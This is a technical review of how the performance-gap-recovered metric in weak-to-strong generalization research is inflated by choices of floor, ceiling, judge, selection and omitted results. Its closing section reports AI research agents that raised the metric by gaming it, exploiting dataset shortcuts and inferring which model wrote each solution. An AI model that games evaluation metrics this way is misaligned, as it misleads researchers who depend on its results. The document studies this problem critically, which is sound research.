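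The same model can be both evaluator and test subject even when no training is involved. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the open-ended steps of a benchmark that also tests Claude Opus 4.7. The model finished third of twelve, so any bias toward its own answers was not enough to put it first, but its score is still harder to interpret than the others.

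The risk grows if the evaluator keeps changing along with the model. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the two may adapt to each other while performance under independent criteria stagnates or declines. A PGR measured only with that evaluator could keep rising while this happens.

### Where judges agree with people

Judges can be very accurate when the task is narrow. Xie and colleagues had a language model write programs that check research answers against detailed criteria, and the results matched human judgments in 108 of 110 cases. The standard is lower for open-ended text because people disagree with each other, and GPT-4 met that standard on UltraFeedback. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, explicitly uses the reliability of human graders as the limit on how well a judge can be expected to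 do.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalised AI responses, five judges from Anthropic and OpenAI ranked the experimental conditions with correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 between pairs of judges. Adding two Gemini judges reduced the lowest correlation to 0.29, which the paper attributes to their incomplete coverage and inflated scores. Judges could also all agree and be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the scoring criteria made judges agree more with each other but not with people. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the panel matched the human consensus only 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

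PGR does not require a judge to use the same scale as people, however. *BenGER* notes that a judge can be stricter than people by a constant amount and still correlate highly with their grades. This strictness lowers all three scores equally, so PGR does not change. PGR also stays the same if a checker wrongly accepts the same share of every model's incorrect answers. In both of the checker errors in *QUEST*, the checker accepted an incorrect answer, but two cases are too few to show whether some models benefit more than others.

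A judge's constant strictness no longer cancels out if the researcher converts grades into pass rates. A judge that takes five points off every answer will fail those that would have passed by less than five points, and the three models may have different numbers of such answers. *BenGER* therefore checks agreement on the pass mark separately from correlation.

The most useful human check for PGR would compare the judge's errors across the three models. People could grade a small sample of each model's responses, and those grades could also be used to correct the judge's scores.

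## Reasoning experiments with checkable answers

Mathematics problems avoid most of the trouble with judges, because a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one. Length and style don't affect the score. Weak-to-strong studies often use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The answer key makes the floor and the student's score fairly trustworthy. The ceiling is less certain, because it depends on how researchers train the strong model, and different methods give very different scores.

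The form of the gold labels also affects the ceiling. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K. It scored 80.4 per cent after training on worked solutions but only 30.9 per cent after training on answers alone, although both sets of labels were correct.

### Right answers with wrong steps

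Guo and colleagues found that many correct answers to competition problems rested on unsound reasoning. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* found a similar discrepancy in training data. Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters solved the same GSM8K problems, and the researchers kept those on which the models' final answers agreed, 89.8 per cent of which were correct. But when GPT-4o checked the steps for mistakes, it passed only 72.5 per cent of the small model's solutions and 76.5 per cent of the large model's. On MATH, 46.1 per cent of the answers were correct, and GPT-4o passed 32.0 per cent of the small model's solutions and 39.2 per cent of the large model's.

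An answer checker would score the two sets of solutions identically, so PGR calculated from its scores cannot distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the same answer. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling model answer 40, 60 and 70 per cent of problems correctly, which gives a PGR of 0.67. If they reach the correct answer by sound reasoning on 30, 36 and 63 per cent of problems, PGR for sound reasoning is only 0.18.

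### Filtering weak solutions without an answer key

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses models that are weak by current standards, but it includes a useful comparison that later studies often lack. The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three sets of a weak model's GSM8K solutions. The first set included every solution. The second included only those whose answer matched the strong model's own, a filter that requires no gold labels. The third included only those whose answer was correct according to the answer key.

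| Weak model | All solutions (%) | Filtered by agreement (%) | Filtered by answer key (%) | Share of the key's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 42.38 | 53.68 | 54.21 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2b | 29.04 | 42.91 | 46.40 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7b | 61.33 | 65.96 | 67.55 | 0.74 |

With Llama2-7b as supervisor, the student trained on solutions filtered by agreement scored 0.53 points lower than the one trained on solutions filtered by the answer key, a difference of 7 of the 1,319 test questions. This comparison tests the filter well because both sets of solutions come from the same source, but it doesn't measure how much of the strong model's ability the student recovered. The paper's PGRs imply that training on the gold solutions gives a ceiling of about 71.95 per cent. Against that ceiling, the PGR is 0.52 with agreement filtering and 0.53 with the answer key, so even perfect filtering of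 these weak solutions would recover only about half the gap.

The strong model's own solutions were better training material. Training on those that matched the answer key gave a score of 64.29, still well below the 71.95 from training on written gold solutions. *Third Eye* found the opposite, that models learned more from their own correct solutions than from reference solutions. So a researcher can't assume in advance which kind of training gives the higher ceiling.

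Further rounds of training brought some students close to the ceiling. The best student supervised by Mistral-7b scored 72.18 per cent on GSM8K, three questions above the ceiling, which gives a PGR of 1.02. The paper reports that its students also scored above the ceiling on the two hardest levels of MATH, which contain 262 of the 500 test problems, but the best student's score over the whole MATH test was 17.0 per cent, below the implied ceiling of 17.8.

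The researchers also tried Llama3-70b. On GSM8K and MATH, a few examples in the prompt already brought out most of its ability, and fine-tuning barely helped or made it worse. A fine-tuned ceiling would therefore be a poor measure of what this model can do. They switched to OlympicArena, a harder benchmark for which they had no training solutions, and reported only accuracies. The student scored 15.65 per cent and its supervisor 11.82 per cent, a difference of 12 problems out of 313.

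### Students above the ceiling

Shi and colleagues extended this kind of filtering in 2025. The weak model answers each training question ten times, and the researchers keep the questions whose most common answer appears often enough. They train the strong model on these questions, have it answer the discarded ones, and apply a second threshold to decide which of those to bring back. Finally, they train the original strong model on both sets. The method's best scores, shown in the table, were above the ceiling in three of the four experiments.

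| Models and test | Floor, ceiling (%) | Gap | PGR, plain student | Threshold settings tried | Best student (%) | Best PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.80, 80.36 | 5.56 | 0.07 | 24 | 81.50 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8, 33.2 | 9.4 | 0.36 | 23 | 35.2 | 1.21 |
| Deepseek, GSM8K | 48.36, 75.66 | 27.30 | 0.51 | 24 | 72.94 | 0.90 |
| Deepseek, MATH | 11.4, 19.6 | 8.2 | 0.66 | 20 | 21.8 | 1.27 |

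The three PGRs above 1 all come from gaps of less than 10 points. The largest lead over a ceiling is 2.2 points, which would give a PGR of only 1.08 if the gap were 27.3 points.

The Deepseek result on MATH comes from 500 test problems. The weak model solved 57, the plain student 84, the ceiling model 98 and the best student 109. The gap is 41 problems, and the best student beat the ceiling by 11. The variance formula gives the PGR of 1.27 a standard error of 0.36 if the three scores are independent, or about 0.25 if the models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5. Either way, the result is compatible with a PGR of 1. Neither standard error includes variation between training runs.

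They also leave out the effect of picking the best of 20 settings. PGR ranged from 0.07 to 1.27 across the settings, with a median of 0.96. The paper describes no separate validation set for choosing the thresholds. If all 20 settings were equally good, with the same correlation of 0.5, the best would score about 2.3 points above their average by luck, adding 0.28 to PGR. The real inflation is probably smaller because some settings were clearly worse than others. But someone without gold labels would not know which setting to use, and the best thresholds differed between all four experiments. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold automatically is an open problem. A third round with three more settings raised the best PGR on this test to 1.34.

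The researchers re-scored 13 of the 20 settings on 5,000 MATH problems. The best student's PGR fell from 1.27 to 1.07, with a standard error of about 0.08 if the scores are independent. Seven of the 13 settings had a PGR above 1 on the small test, but only three did on the large one. A different setting came first on the large test, with a PGR of 1.11.

This drop is consistent with noise and selection, but overlap between the training and test questions may also have contributed. The paper calls the larger test set untrained, but it takes its training questions from *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, which divided all the MATH problems outside the 500 into two training sets. The student may therefore have trained on some of the 5,000 test questions. The ceiling model would have seen gold solutions to those questions and the student only model-written ones, so the overlap would probably lower PGR.

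The Llama 3 results may have a different problem. If fine-tuning barely helps Llama3-70b on these benchmarks, or harms it, the fine-tuned ceiling model could score lower than Llama3-70b does with good prompting. A student could then beat the ceiling just because training harmed it less.

### Ceilings from reinforcement learning

More recent work often trains the ceiling model by reinforcement learning. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training reinforces the solutions whose answers were correct. This method needs an answer key but no pre-written solutions.

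Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, use such a ceiling for their measure, Reasoning Gap Recovered, which has the same formula as PGR. The weak teacher, also trained by reinforcement learning, writes long solutions, and the strong student learns to imitate them. In the abstract, they claim a recovery of close to 94 per cent. That figure comes from MATH, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. The teacher scored 59.0 per cent, the student 79.0 and the ceiling model 80.2.

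But the researchers had used the answer key to remove every teacher solution with a wrong answer. Without that filter, the student scored 71.2 and recovered 57.5 per cent of the gap. This lower figure is closer to what PGR is meant to measure, because the researchers did not use the answer key to choose the student's training data.

The same strong model scored 70.4 per cent when trained on LIMO, a collection of high-quality worked solutions. The LIMO solutions answer different questions, so this score is not an exact replacement for the ceiling, but it shows how much the training method matters.

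| Ceiling | Ceiling score (%) | Ratio, all teacher solutions | Ratio, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating LIMO solutions | 70.4 | 1.07 | 1.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The student trained on unfiltered solutions thus recovered a little over half of the gap or all of it, depending on the choice of ceiling.

A student trained only on the teacher solutions with wrong answers scored 70.2, a ratio of 0.53. This was almost the same score as when it was trained on all the teacher's solutions. Some of the wrong solutions probably contain many correct steps. Still, the result suggests that the student mostly learned to write out long, structured reasoning, which brought out an ability it already had. A high ratio is therefore poor evidence that the teacher's answers were good.

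The measure was misleading on AMC, a competition test with 40 problems. A 7-billion-parameter teacher solved 26, its 14-billion-parameter student 23 and the ceiling model 24. The student did worse than both, but its ratio was 150 per cent because the gap between the ceiling model and the teacher was −2 problems. With filtered solutions, the student solved 25, but the ratio fell to 50 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues report an average recovery of 52.6 per cent for the unfiltered student, which is the mean of its ratios on five benchmarks, including the 150 per cent. Yet the student's average score across the benchmarks was 49.88 per cent, below its teacher's 50.47. The ceiling model averaged 54.71, so recovery calculated from these averages is −14 per cent.

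The paper also gives two MATH scores for the same student, 80.0 in one table and 78.8 in another. The scores may come from separate evaluations, since the researchers sampled one answer per question at random. Because the gap is only 2.8 points, this 1.2-point difference lowers the ratio from 0.79 to 0.36.

### Training budgets and repeated attempts

A ceiling from reinforcement learning also depends on when training stops. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning to see which tokens the training made more or less likely. It then rewards a stronger student for shifting its token probabilities in the same direction. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, this raised a 7-billion-parameter student from 56.7 to 63.1 per cent. The small model scored 51.3 per cent after its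 training, and imitating it directly lowered the student to about 50 per cent.

For the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, transferring the small model's change generally gave the 7-billion-parameter model a higher score than training it directly. The direct run took about 320 hours on 32 processors for 1,500 steps. If a researcher used that run's score as the ceiling, PGR could be above 1 because the run was too short. Feng and colleagues report raw gains and no recovery ratio.

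A short training run can also make the measured ceiling too low when the ceiling model is trained by imitation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained models on long mathematical solutions and found that scores on several tests outside mathematics fell early in training and recovered slowly. A ceiling model tested during that dip would score too low.

Other recent methods call for a different comparison with the ceiling model. *SwS* (2025) and *Trust Functions* (2026) both use a generally weaker teacher to supply answers for a student's reinforcement learning. *Trust Functions* reports recovering roughly 90 per cent of the gap on a difficult mathematics test. *Allspark* (2026) leaves the strong model unchanged and has a trained weak model contribute to its reasoning while it solves a problem. A fair ceiling for such a method might need the same help at test time.

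The number of attempts per problem also matters. Researchers can score a single answer from the model or use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is correct. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, the Llama 2 student trained on the strong model's solutions scored 63.8 per cent with single answers, and the student trained on both models' solutions scored 62.6. With ten attempts, the second student led by 86.3 to 81.1, apparently because its solutions were more varied. Switching from one attempt to ten would therefore change which student had the higher PGR.

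*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), which is not a weak-to-strong study, found a similar effect. When models had a single attempt, training on solutions from several teachers beat training on one teacher's in all 32 comparisons, by 12.8 points on average. With 64 attempts, the average lead fell to 4.1 points, and training on one teacher's solutions did better in four comparisons.

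### What a PGR above 1 can mean

When a student beats the ceiling model, the lead may be due to chance, or the researchers may have picked the luckiest of many students. If the student really is better, the weak labels may have taught it something that gold labels could not, or the researchers may have trained the ceiling model badly. The last two explanations are easy to confuse because the student and the ceiling model start as the same model. Any real lead shows that the ceiling was below the model's full ability.

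A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations.

1. Choose the training method and thresholds on validation problems, then fix them before testing. If the lead disappears on new problems, selection probably explains much of it.
2. Retrain the student and ceiling model several times and test them on problems that neither has seen. The quantity to estimate is the difference between their scores, which avoids dividing by a small gap. For a true lead of 2.2 points, as in the Deepseek experiment, about 2,700 problems would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and ignoring variation between training runs.
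3. Train the ceiling model again with the student's method, but use the answer key wherever the student relied on weak labels or its own confidence. Give it the same number of settings to try, and also test a prompted model and one trained by reinforcement learning. If one of these catches up with the student, the original ceiling was too low.
4. Have people check the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers from both models.

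If the student keeps its lead through all four steps, the gain is probably real, though a better ceiling could still exist. None of these studies has applied all four steps. The larger test by Shi and colleagues covers part of the second step. The reinforcement-learning ceiling used by Yuan and colleagues covers part of the third, and their 7-billion-parameter student with filtered solutions still beat that ceiling on three of the five tests. The student led by two problems out of 40 on AMC and four out of 272 on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the reported averages imply a lead of about ten out of 198.

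## Choices of floor, ceiling and reported cases that raise the score

After training and scoring the models, a researcher must still choose which score counts as a PGR of 0, which counts as 1, and which results to average. Each choice can change PGR by tens of percentage points. *Trust Functions*, published in June 2026, is a useful example because it uses a different floor from Burns and colleagues and reports enough scores to calculate PGR both ways.

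### How *Trust Functions* measures recovery

*Trust Functions* tries to pick out the weak teacher's correct labels. It uses questions with known answers to train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict whether the teacher's answer is right from the teacher's internal activations at the last token of that answer. The trust function then scores the teacher's answers on another dataset, and the strong student trains on the answers with the highest scores. In the general-knowledge experiments, the trust function learns from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the students learn from five other multiple-choice benchmarks.

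The paper's recovery formula puts the untrained student where PGR normally has the weak supervisor:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{gold-trained student} - \text{untrained student}}$$

The paper calls recovery "near-lossless" when a significance test finds no difference between the trust-filtered student and the gold-trained one. The test uses only the questions that one student got right and the other got wrong. If the students are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. In 21 comparisons across general knowledge, mathematics and chess, the gold-trained student was significantly better in seven, the trust-filtered student was significantly better in five, and the other nine count as near-lossless.

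Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two models are equal. The researchers chose the direction of each one-sided test after seeing which student had scored higher, which doubles the chance of a false positive. Doubling the p-values corrects for this, but it also raises the number of near-lossless results from 9 to 14. A stricter test therefore makes the method look closer to gold labels, and so would a smaller test set. A better approach is to choose a margin in advance, such as one point, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

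### The untrained student or the weak teacher as the floor

The choice of floor matters most when the student is already good at the task. In one general-knowledge experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo2 family teaches a 13-billion-parameter one. The teacher scores 43.1 per cent, but the student scores 73.8 before any training. Plain training on randomly chosen weak labels raises the student's score to 74.7, while training on gold labels instead raises it to 81.2.

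The paper reports that plain weak training recovers 12 per cent of the gap. With the teacher as the floor, the same score gives a PGR of 83 per cent, and the untrained student, which has learned nothing from the teacher, would get 81 per cent. These last two figures, like the rest of the table's two right-hand columns, come from applying the standard PGR formula to the paper's scores.

| 13-billion-parameter student | Score (%) | Floor: untrained student (73.8) | Floor: teacher (43.1) | Floor: gold-trained small model (49.6) |
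|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.8 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Plain weak labels | 74.7 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Trust-filtered weak labels | 80.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gold labels | 81.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If $u$ is the untrained student's PGR with the teacher as the floor, and $R$ is the recovery measured from the untrained student, the PGR measured from the teacher is

$$u + (1-u)R$$

Here $u$ is 0.81, so any gain from training falls in the top 19 per cent of the scale. The lead of trust-filtered labels over plain labels shrinks from 84 percentage points to 16.

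A low floor can also hide a drop in the student's performance. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, plain weak training lowered the same student's score from 65.4 per cent to 54.2. The paper uses the student's starting score as the floor and reports a recovery of −77 per cent. The standard formula uses the teacher's score of 33.4 as the floor. With the gold-trained student's 80.0 as the ceiling, it gives a PGR of 45 per cent, which would look like moderate success. Burns and colleagues found similar cases in chess, where students of much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

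The right floor depends on the question. Burns and colleagues wanted to know how far a strong model can get beyond its supervisor, so they needed the teacher's score as the floor. The untrained student's score is the right floor for testing whether the weak labels helped at all. A high PGR measured from the teacher's score is often quoted as if it showed that they did.

Another difference is that Burns and colleagues first train the weak supervisor on gold labels, whereas the general-knowledge teachers in *Trust Functions* have no training on the task. The nearest equivalent to the floor in Burns and colleagues is therefore the small model's score after training on gold labels, 49.6 per cent, as in the last column of the table. This recalculation changes only the floor, but a teacher trained on gold labels would also have given better labels, so the student's score would probably have changed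 too.

Using the untrained student as the floor makes the ratio less precise. In the OLMo2 example, it reduces the gap from 38.1 points to 7.4, so the same noise in the student's score moves the ratio five times as far. The untrained score also depends on the prompt. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the largest models did about as well on many tasks with five gold-labelled examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning, so a floor measured with such a prompt would leave almost no gap.

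The untrained student can also be a more lenient floor than the teacher. In the chess experiments, where models read a description of a position and name the best move, untrained models often fail to write a valid move at all, so *Trust Functions* sets the floor to 0. An untrained teacher would have been useless, so the researchers first trained it on 10,000 labelled puzzles, which brought the OLMo2 teacher to 28.5 per cent. Its 13-billion-parameter student scored 38.3 per cent with plain weak labels and 54.5 per cent with gold labels. Recovery is therefore 70 per cent with a floor of 0, but 38 per cent with the teacher's score as the floor.

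Some of that 70 per cent comes from learning the format, which a few gold labels could have taught the student directly. The paper's results for another family, Qwen3, show how much a floor trained on gold labels can lower recovery. After plain training on 50,000 weakly labelled puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 27.0 per cent. In a separate experiment, the same model scored 28.4 after training on 10,000 gold-labelled puzzles, as many as the teacher had used. With 28.4 as the floor, the weakly trained student's recovery would fall from the paper's 74 per cent to about −17 per cent. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the same change lowers recovery from 96 per cent to 79.

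Floors can even change within one table, probably by accident. In an experiment with a Llama student on mathematics, the untrained student scored 45.76 per cent, the trust-filtered student 51.08 and the gold-trained student 51.72. The paper's formula gives a recovery of 89.3 per cent, but the table reports 92.2, which is what the formula gives with the teacher's score of 43.52 as the floor. The recoveries for the three competing methods in the same table all use the untrained student's score as the floor. The difference is small, but it shows why a paper should print the raw scores beside every ratio.

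A lower floor raises PGR for any student that scores below the ceiling. The remedy is to report the scores of the teacher, the untrained student and, if the teacher had gold labels, the student trained on those labels, so that readers can calculate whichever ratio answers their question.

### Ceilings that are too low

A low ceiling raises PGR for any student above the floor, because it shrinks the denominator. If the gold-trained OLMo2 student had scored two points higher, recovery with trust-filtered labels would have been 76 per cent instead of 96.

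One cause of a low ceiling is too little training data. In the general-knowledge experiments, *Trust Functions* gives the gold-trained student only as many labels as the teacher answered correctly, up to 2,000. This fairly compares two equally sized sets of labels, but it does not measure how well the student could do with all the available gold labels.

The chess results show how far the two can diverge. The table gives the scores of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student for different numbers of training puzzles. The last two columns give ratios calculated with the paper's floor of 0. The first ratio compares the trust-filtered student with a gold-trained student given the same number of puzzles, and the second compares it with the best gold-trained score for any number of puzzles, 38.7 per cent.

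| Training puzzles | Gold labels (%) | Trust-filtered labels (%) | Ratio, same number of gold labels | Ratio, best gold-trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.43 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 28.4 | 30.2 | 1.06 | 0.78 |
| 25,000 | 38.7 | 33.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 50,000 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Trained on 5,000 puzzles, the student solves fewer than 6 per cent of the test puzzles but has a ratio of 1.43. The gold-trained student, whose score is the ceiling, did worse with 50,000 puzzles than with 25,000, perhaps because of ordinary variation between training runs or because its settings suited the smaller set better. The main experiments use 50,000, so their ceiling for this student is the lower of the two.

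The number of gold labels probably also explains why one 8-billion-parameter student has three different ceilings in the mathematics experiments. Its gold-trained score is 27.4, 28.7 or 28.4 per cent, depending on which teacher the experiment uses. With the weakest teacher, the paper reports a recovery of 91 per cent against a ceiling of 27.4, but the recovery would have been 79 per cent against a ceiling of 28.7.

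Poor tuning of the gold-trained model makes the ceiling too low, as too little data does. This happens when a researcher leaves it on default settings but tries many settings for a new weak-supervision method. The remedy is to give both models the same amount of tuning and to check whether more gold data still raises the ceiling.

A ceiling can also be low because the student's training method has an advantage unrelated to its labels. The chess method selects 50,000 puzzles that the trust function rates as reliable. These tend to be easier, which may make them better training material. One test kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the gold ones. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 39.9 per cent with ordinary gold training, 43.6 with gold moves on the selected puzzles and 44.1 with the teacher's moves on those puzzles. So 3.7 points of the 4.2-point lead over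 gold labels came from the choice of puzzles. When the ceiling model is also trained on the selected puzzles, recovery falls from 110 per cent to 101.

The pattern does not hold for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students, which did slightly worse with gold moves on the selected puzzles than with ordinary gold training. Researchers therefore have to run this comparison for each student and can't apply a standard correction.

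The gold labels may be poor. *Trust Functions* argues that this happens in chess, where the gold label is the single best move listed for each puzzle. The researchers used Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any person, to evaluate the teacher's moves that the trust function had accepted but the dataset marked as wrong. Many scored higher than the listed move, and 66.1 per cent led to a winning mate. Fewer than 5 per cent of the selected puzzles had such a disputed move. Replacing those moves with the listed ones lowered the four students' scores by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

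This is good evidence that some of the dataset's "wrong" moves are fine, but weaker evidence that bad gold labels explain why students sometimes beat the ceiling. Many of the disputed moves may be alternative ways to mate, which are no worse than the listed move but no better as training material. The test also gives credit only for the listed move, so a student that learned to play a better one would be marked wrong. Using Stockfish to correct the labels in both the training and test sets would address both problems. Outside chess there is usually no equivalent of Stockfish, so a researcher would have to ask experts to relabel a sample.

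A low ceiling is a valid reference if the paper describes it accurately. For example, a developer who can afford 2,000 gold labels may want to know whether 2,000 weak labels would do as well, and a student trained on 2,000 gold labels is the right comparison. Full recovery then means that the weak labels worked as well as that many gold labels. Presenting the score as the share of the strong model's full ability would be misleading. If the ceiling is low because of careless tuning, the score measures neither how the weak labels compare with gold labels nor how much of the strong model's full ability was recovered.

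The comparison should also count all the gold labels that the weak method uses. The chess trust function learned from labelled puzzles in the same collection as the student's puzzles. A developer with those labels could have trained the student on them directly, so a fairer ceiling would be a gold-trained student that also learned from those labels.

### Results that researchers leave out or cap

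*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* leaves PGR blank wherever the weak model beats the ceiling model. This happened twice when Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, the supervisor scored 89.4 per cent, the student 86.6 and the ceiling model 89.1. On a set of moral judgments, they scored 89.4, 66.9 and 86.5. The paper is right to leave these ratios out, because the formula would have given PGRs of about 9 and 8 to students that did worse than their supervisor.

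Leaving out these two cases still makes plain weak training look better, because both were bad results for it. The student averages 0.9 points below its supervisor over the 14 combinations of models and tasks with a valid PGR, and 2.4 points below over all 16. The omission reduces the lead of the paper's own filtering method over plain training from 4.9 points to 4.1. Omitting cases tends to raise the average when supervisors close to the ceiling also produce disappointing students, but in another study the omitted cases could be good ones, and leaving them out would lower the average.

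This check is possible because the paper's tables include all the accuracies. A researcher who drops a ratio should also report all the accuracies, state the rule for dropping it, and give the average raw gain over every case.

EleutherAI had a clearer reason to exclude its four datasets with near-perfect scores, and it explains the decision. One of its graphs also cuts off some extremely low PGRs. That would normally make a method look better than it was, but EleutherAI discloses the cut and says the methods in the graph performed poorly.

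Researchers might also cap PGR, counting values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The first cap raises the average and the second lowers it. The PGRs for plain weak training in the same 14 cases show how much the summary can vary.

| Summary of the 14 valid cases | PGR |
|---|---|
| Average | −0.38 |
| Average with negative values set to 0 | 0.18 |
| Median | 0.20 |
| Ratio of averages | −0.11 |

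Capping the PGRs turns an average loss into an apparent recovery of 18 per cent. Five of the 14 students did worse than their supervisors, and three of those had PGRs below −2. The median involves no cap, but it also doesn't show how bad the worst cases were. The safest summary is the ratio of averages together with the number of students that did worse than their supervisors. Capping a graph's axis is harmless if the values beyond the cap appear as numbers.

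### Choosing seeds, checkpoints and methods on test labels

Picking the best of several training runs by test score raises PGR even if the runs differ only by chance. Suppose a method's true PGR is 0.50, the gap is 5 points and scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs. The best of five students will score about 1.2 points above the average, which raises PGR to 0.73. If the researcher also uses the best of five ceiling models, PGR is about 0.59. Using the best of five floor models as well would remove the bias on average, but reporting the mean over all runs is simpler.

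Choosing a checkpoint on gold test labels raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and by more on the language benchmarks. On those benchmarks, Burns and colleagues found that it gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than stopping according to weak labels, the method they used for their main results. Someone without ground truth could therefore have gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

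Using gold labels to choose when to stop training can also distort comparisons between methods. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, choosing the stopping point with gold labels rather than weak labels added about 15 points for plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss, which already reduces overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes. A researcher who used gold labels to stop both would understate the benefit of the confidence loss by about 10 points.

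Using a separate gold-labelled validation set to decide when to stop training prevents lucky test results from raising the score. It still gives the model unfair help, because someone supervising a model on a task without ground truth would have no such set. EleutherAI avoids both problems by using weak labels to decide when to stop and keeping a separate gold-labelled test set for the final scores.

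In chess, *Trust Functions* tests each model with three ways of sampling its answers and reports the best result. It does the same for the gold-trained models, so the effect on recovery is probably small, but choosing the sampling method on separate puzzles would avoid it. In the general-knowledge experiments, the paper uses gold labels to count how many answers the teacher got right, then bases the number of weak labels to keep on that count. It never uses gold labels to choose individual examples, but a user without them would have to set the number some other way.

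For that situation, the paper proposes using a small labelled sample to find a trust score above which, with high confidence, no more than 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. In a chess test with 3,000 labelled puzzles, the chosen threshold kept 16.1 per cent of the data, and the error rate on new puzzles was below 10 per cent. But the guarantee applies only to a threshold fixed in advance, and the researchers had picked theirs from 3,000 candidates. After they corrected for this, the lowest error rate they could guarantee was about 15 per cent, so no threshold met the 10 per cent limit. They suggest considering fewer candidates, or choosing the threshold on one half of the sample and checking it on the other.

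Selection among whole methods is the hardest to see, because a paper usually presents only the methods that worked. Burns and colleagues are unusually open about it. They disclose that they repeatedly checked results against ground truth, with GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks held out. They also say in an appendix that they tuned their settings only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 datasets. They list many methods that brought no consistent improvement, including stronger regularisation, data augmentation and averaging a model's weights during training.

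Because GPT-4 was held out, the nearly 80 per cent recovery with the confidence loss is less likely to result from repeated testing. Repeated testing could still have raised it, because the figure is a median over all the tasks, including those used for tuning. A median over the untouched tasks alone would be a cleaner estimate. Their statement also mentions nothing held out for chess or reward modelling except GPT-4 itself, so repeated testing may have inflated those results more. The problem is more pressing when AI agents do the research, because they can try far more methods against the same test labels than a person can.

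## What happened when AI agents optimised the metric

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the goal of raising PGR and let them choose their own training methods. The agents came close to full recovery on the main task, but they also found several ways to raise the score that did not involve learning from a weak supervisor.

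### Nine agents and a scoring service

The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

Each of the three tasks has two possible answers. In the chat task, the student predicts which of two responses is better. It trains on pairs from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose gold labels are human preferences. In the mathematics and programming tasks, the student decides whether a solution to a problem is correct. Each task has one test set that resembles the training data and one that is out-of-distribution. For programming, the out-of-distribution set consists of harder problems from the same collection.

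The agents had no access to gold labels. They could send predictions as often as they liked to a remote service, which returned a PGR each time. They also shared findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, because without one the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

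Some of the agents' methods look like real advances in weak supervision. Two of them, for example, use no gold labels in training. The first, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be right by combining the supervisor's confidence with the untrained strong model's prediction for the pair, then trains the student on the corrected labels. The second reached 0.93, partly by adjusting the student until swapping the order of the two responses no longer changed its prediction.

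The method that scored 0.93 also averages the predictions of 16 separately trained students. Averaging often raises accuracy regardless of where the labels came from. Wen and colleagues describe the ceiling only as the strong model trained on ground truth. If that was a single model, some of the 0.93 comes from averaging, and a ceiling that averaged 16 models trained on ground truth would probably give a lower PGR.

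### Raising PGR without better supervision

The researchers found four kinds of gaming, none of which they had predicted.

Some agents used shortcuts in the datasets. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could accept the solutions that gave that answer and reject the rest. In programming, the researchers had collected solutions from many language models so that no single model's style would reveal whether a solution was correct. An agent grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

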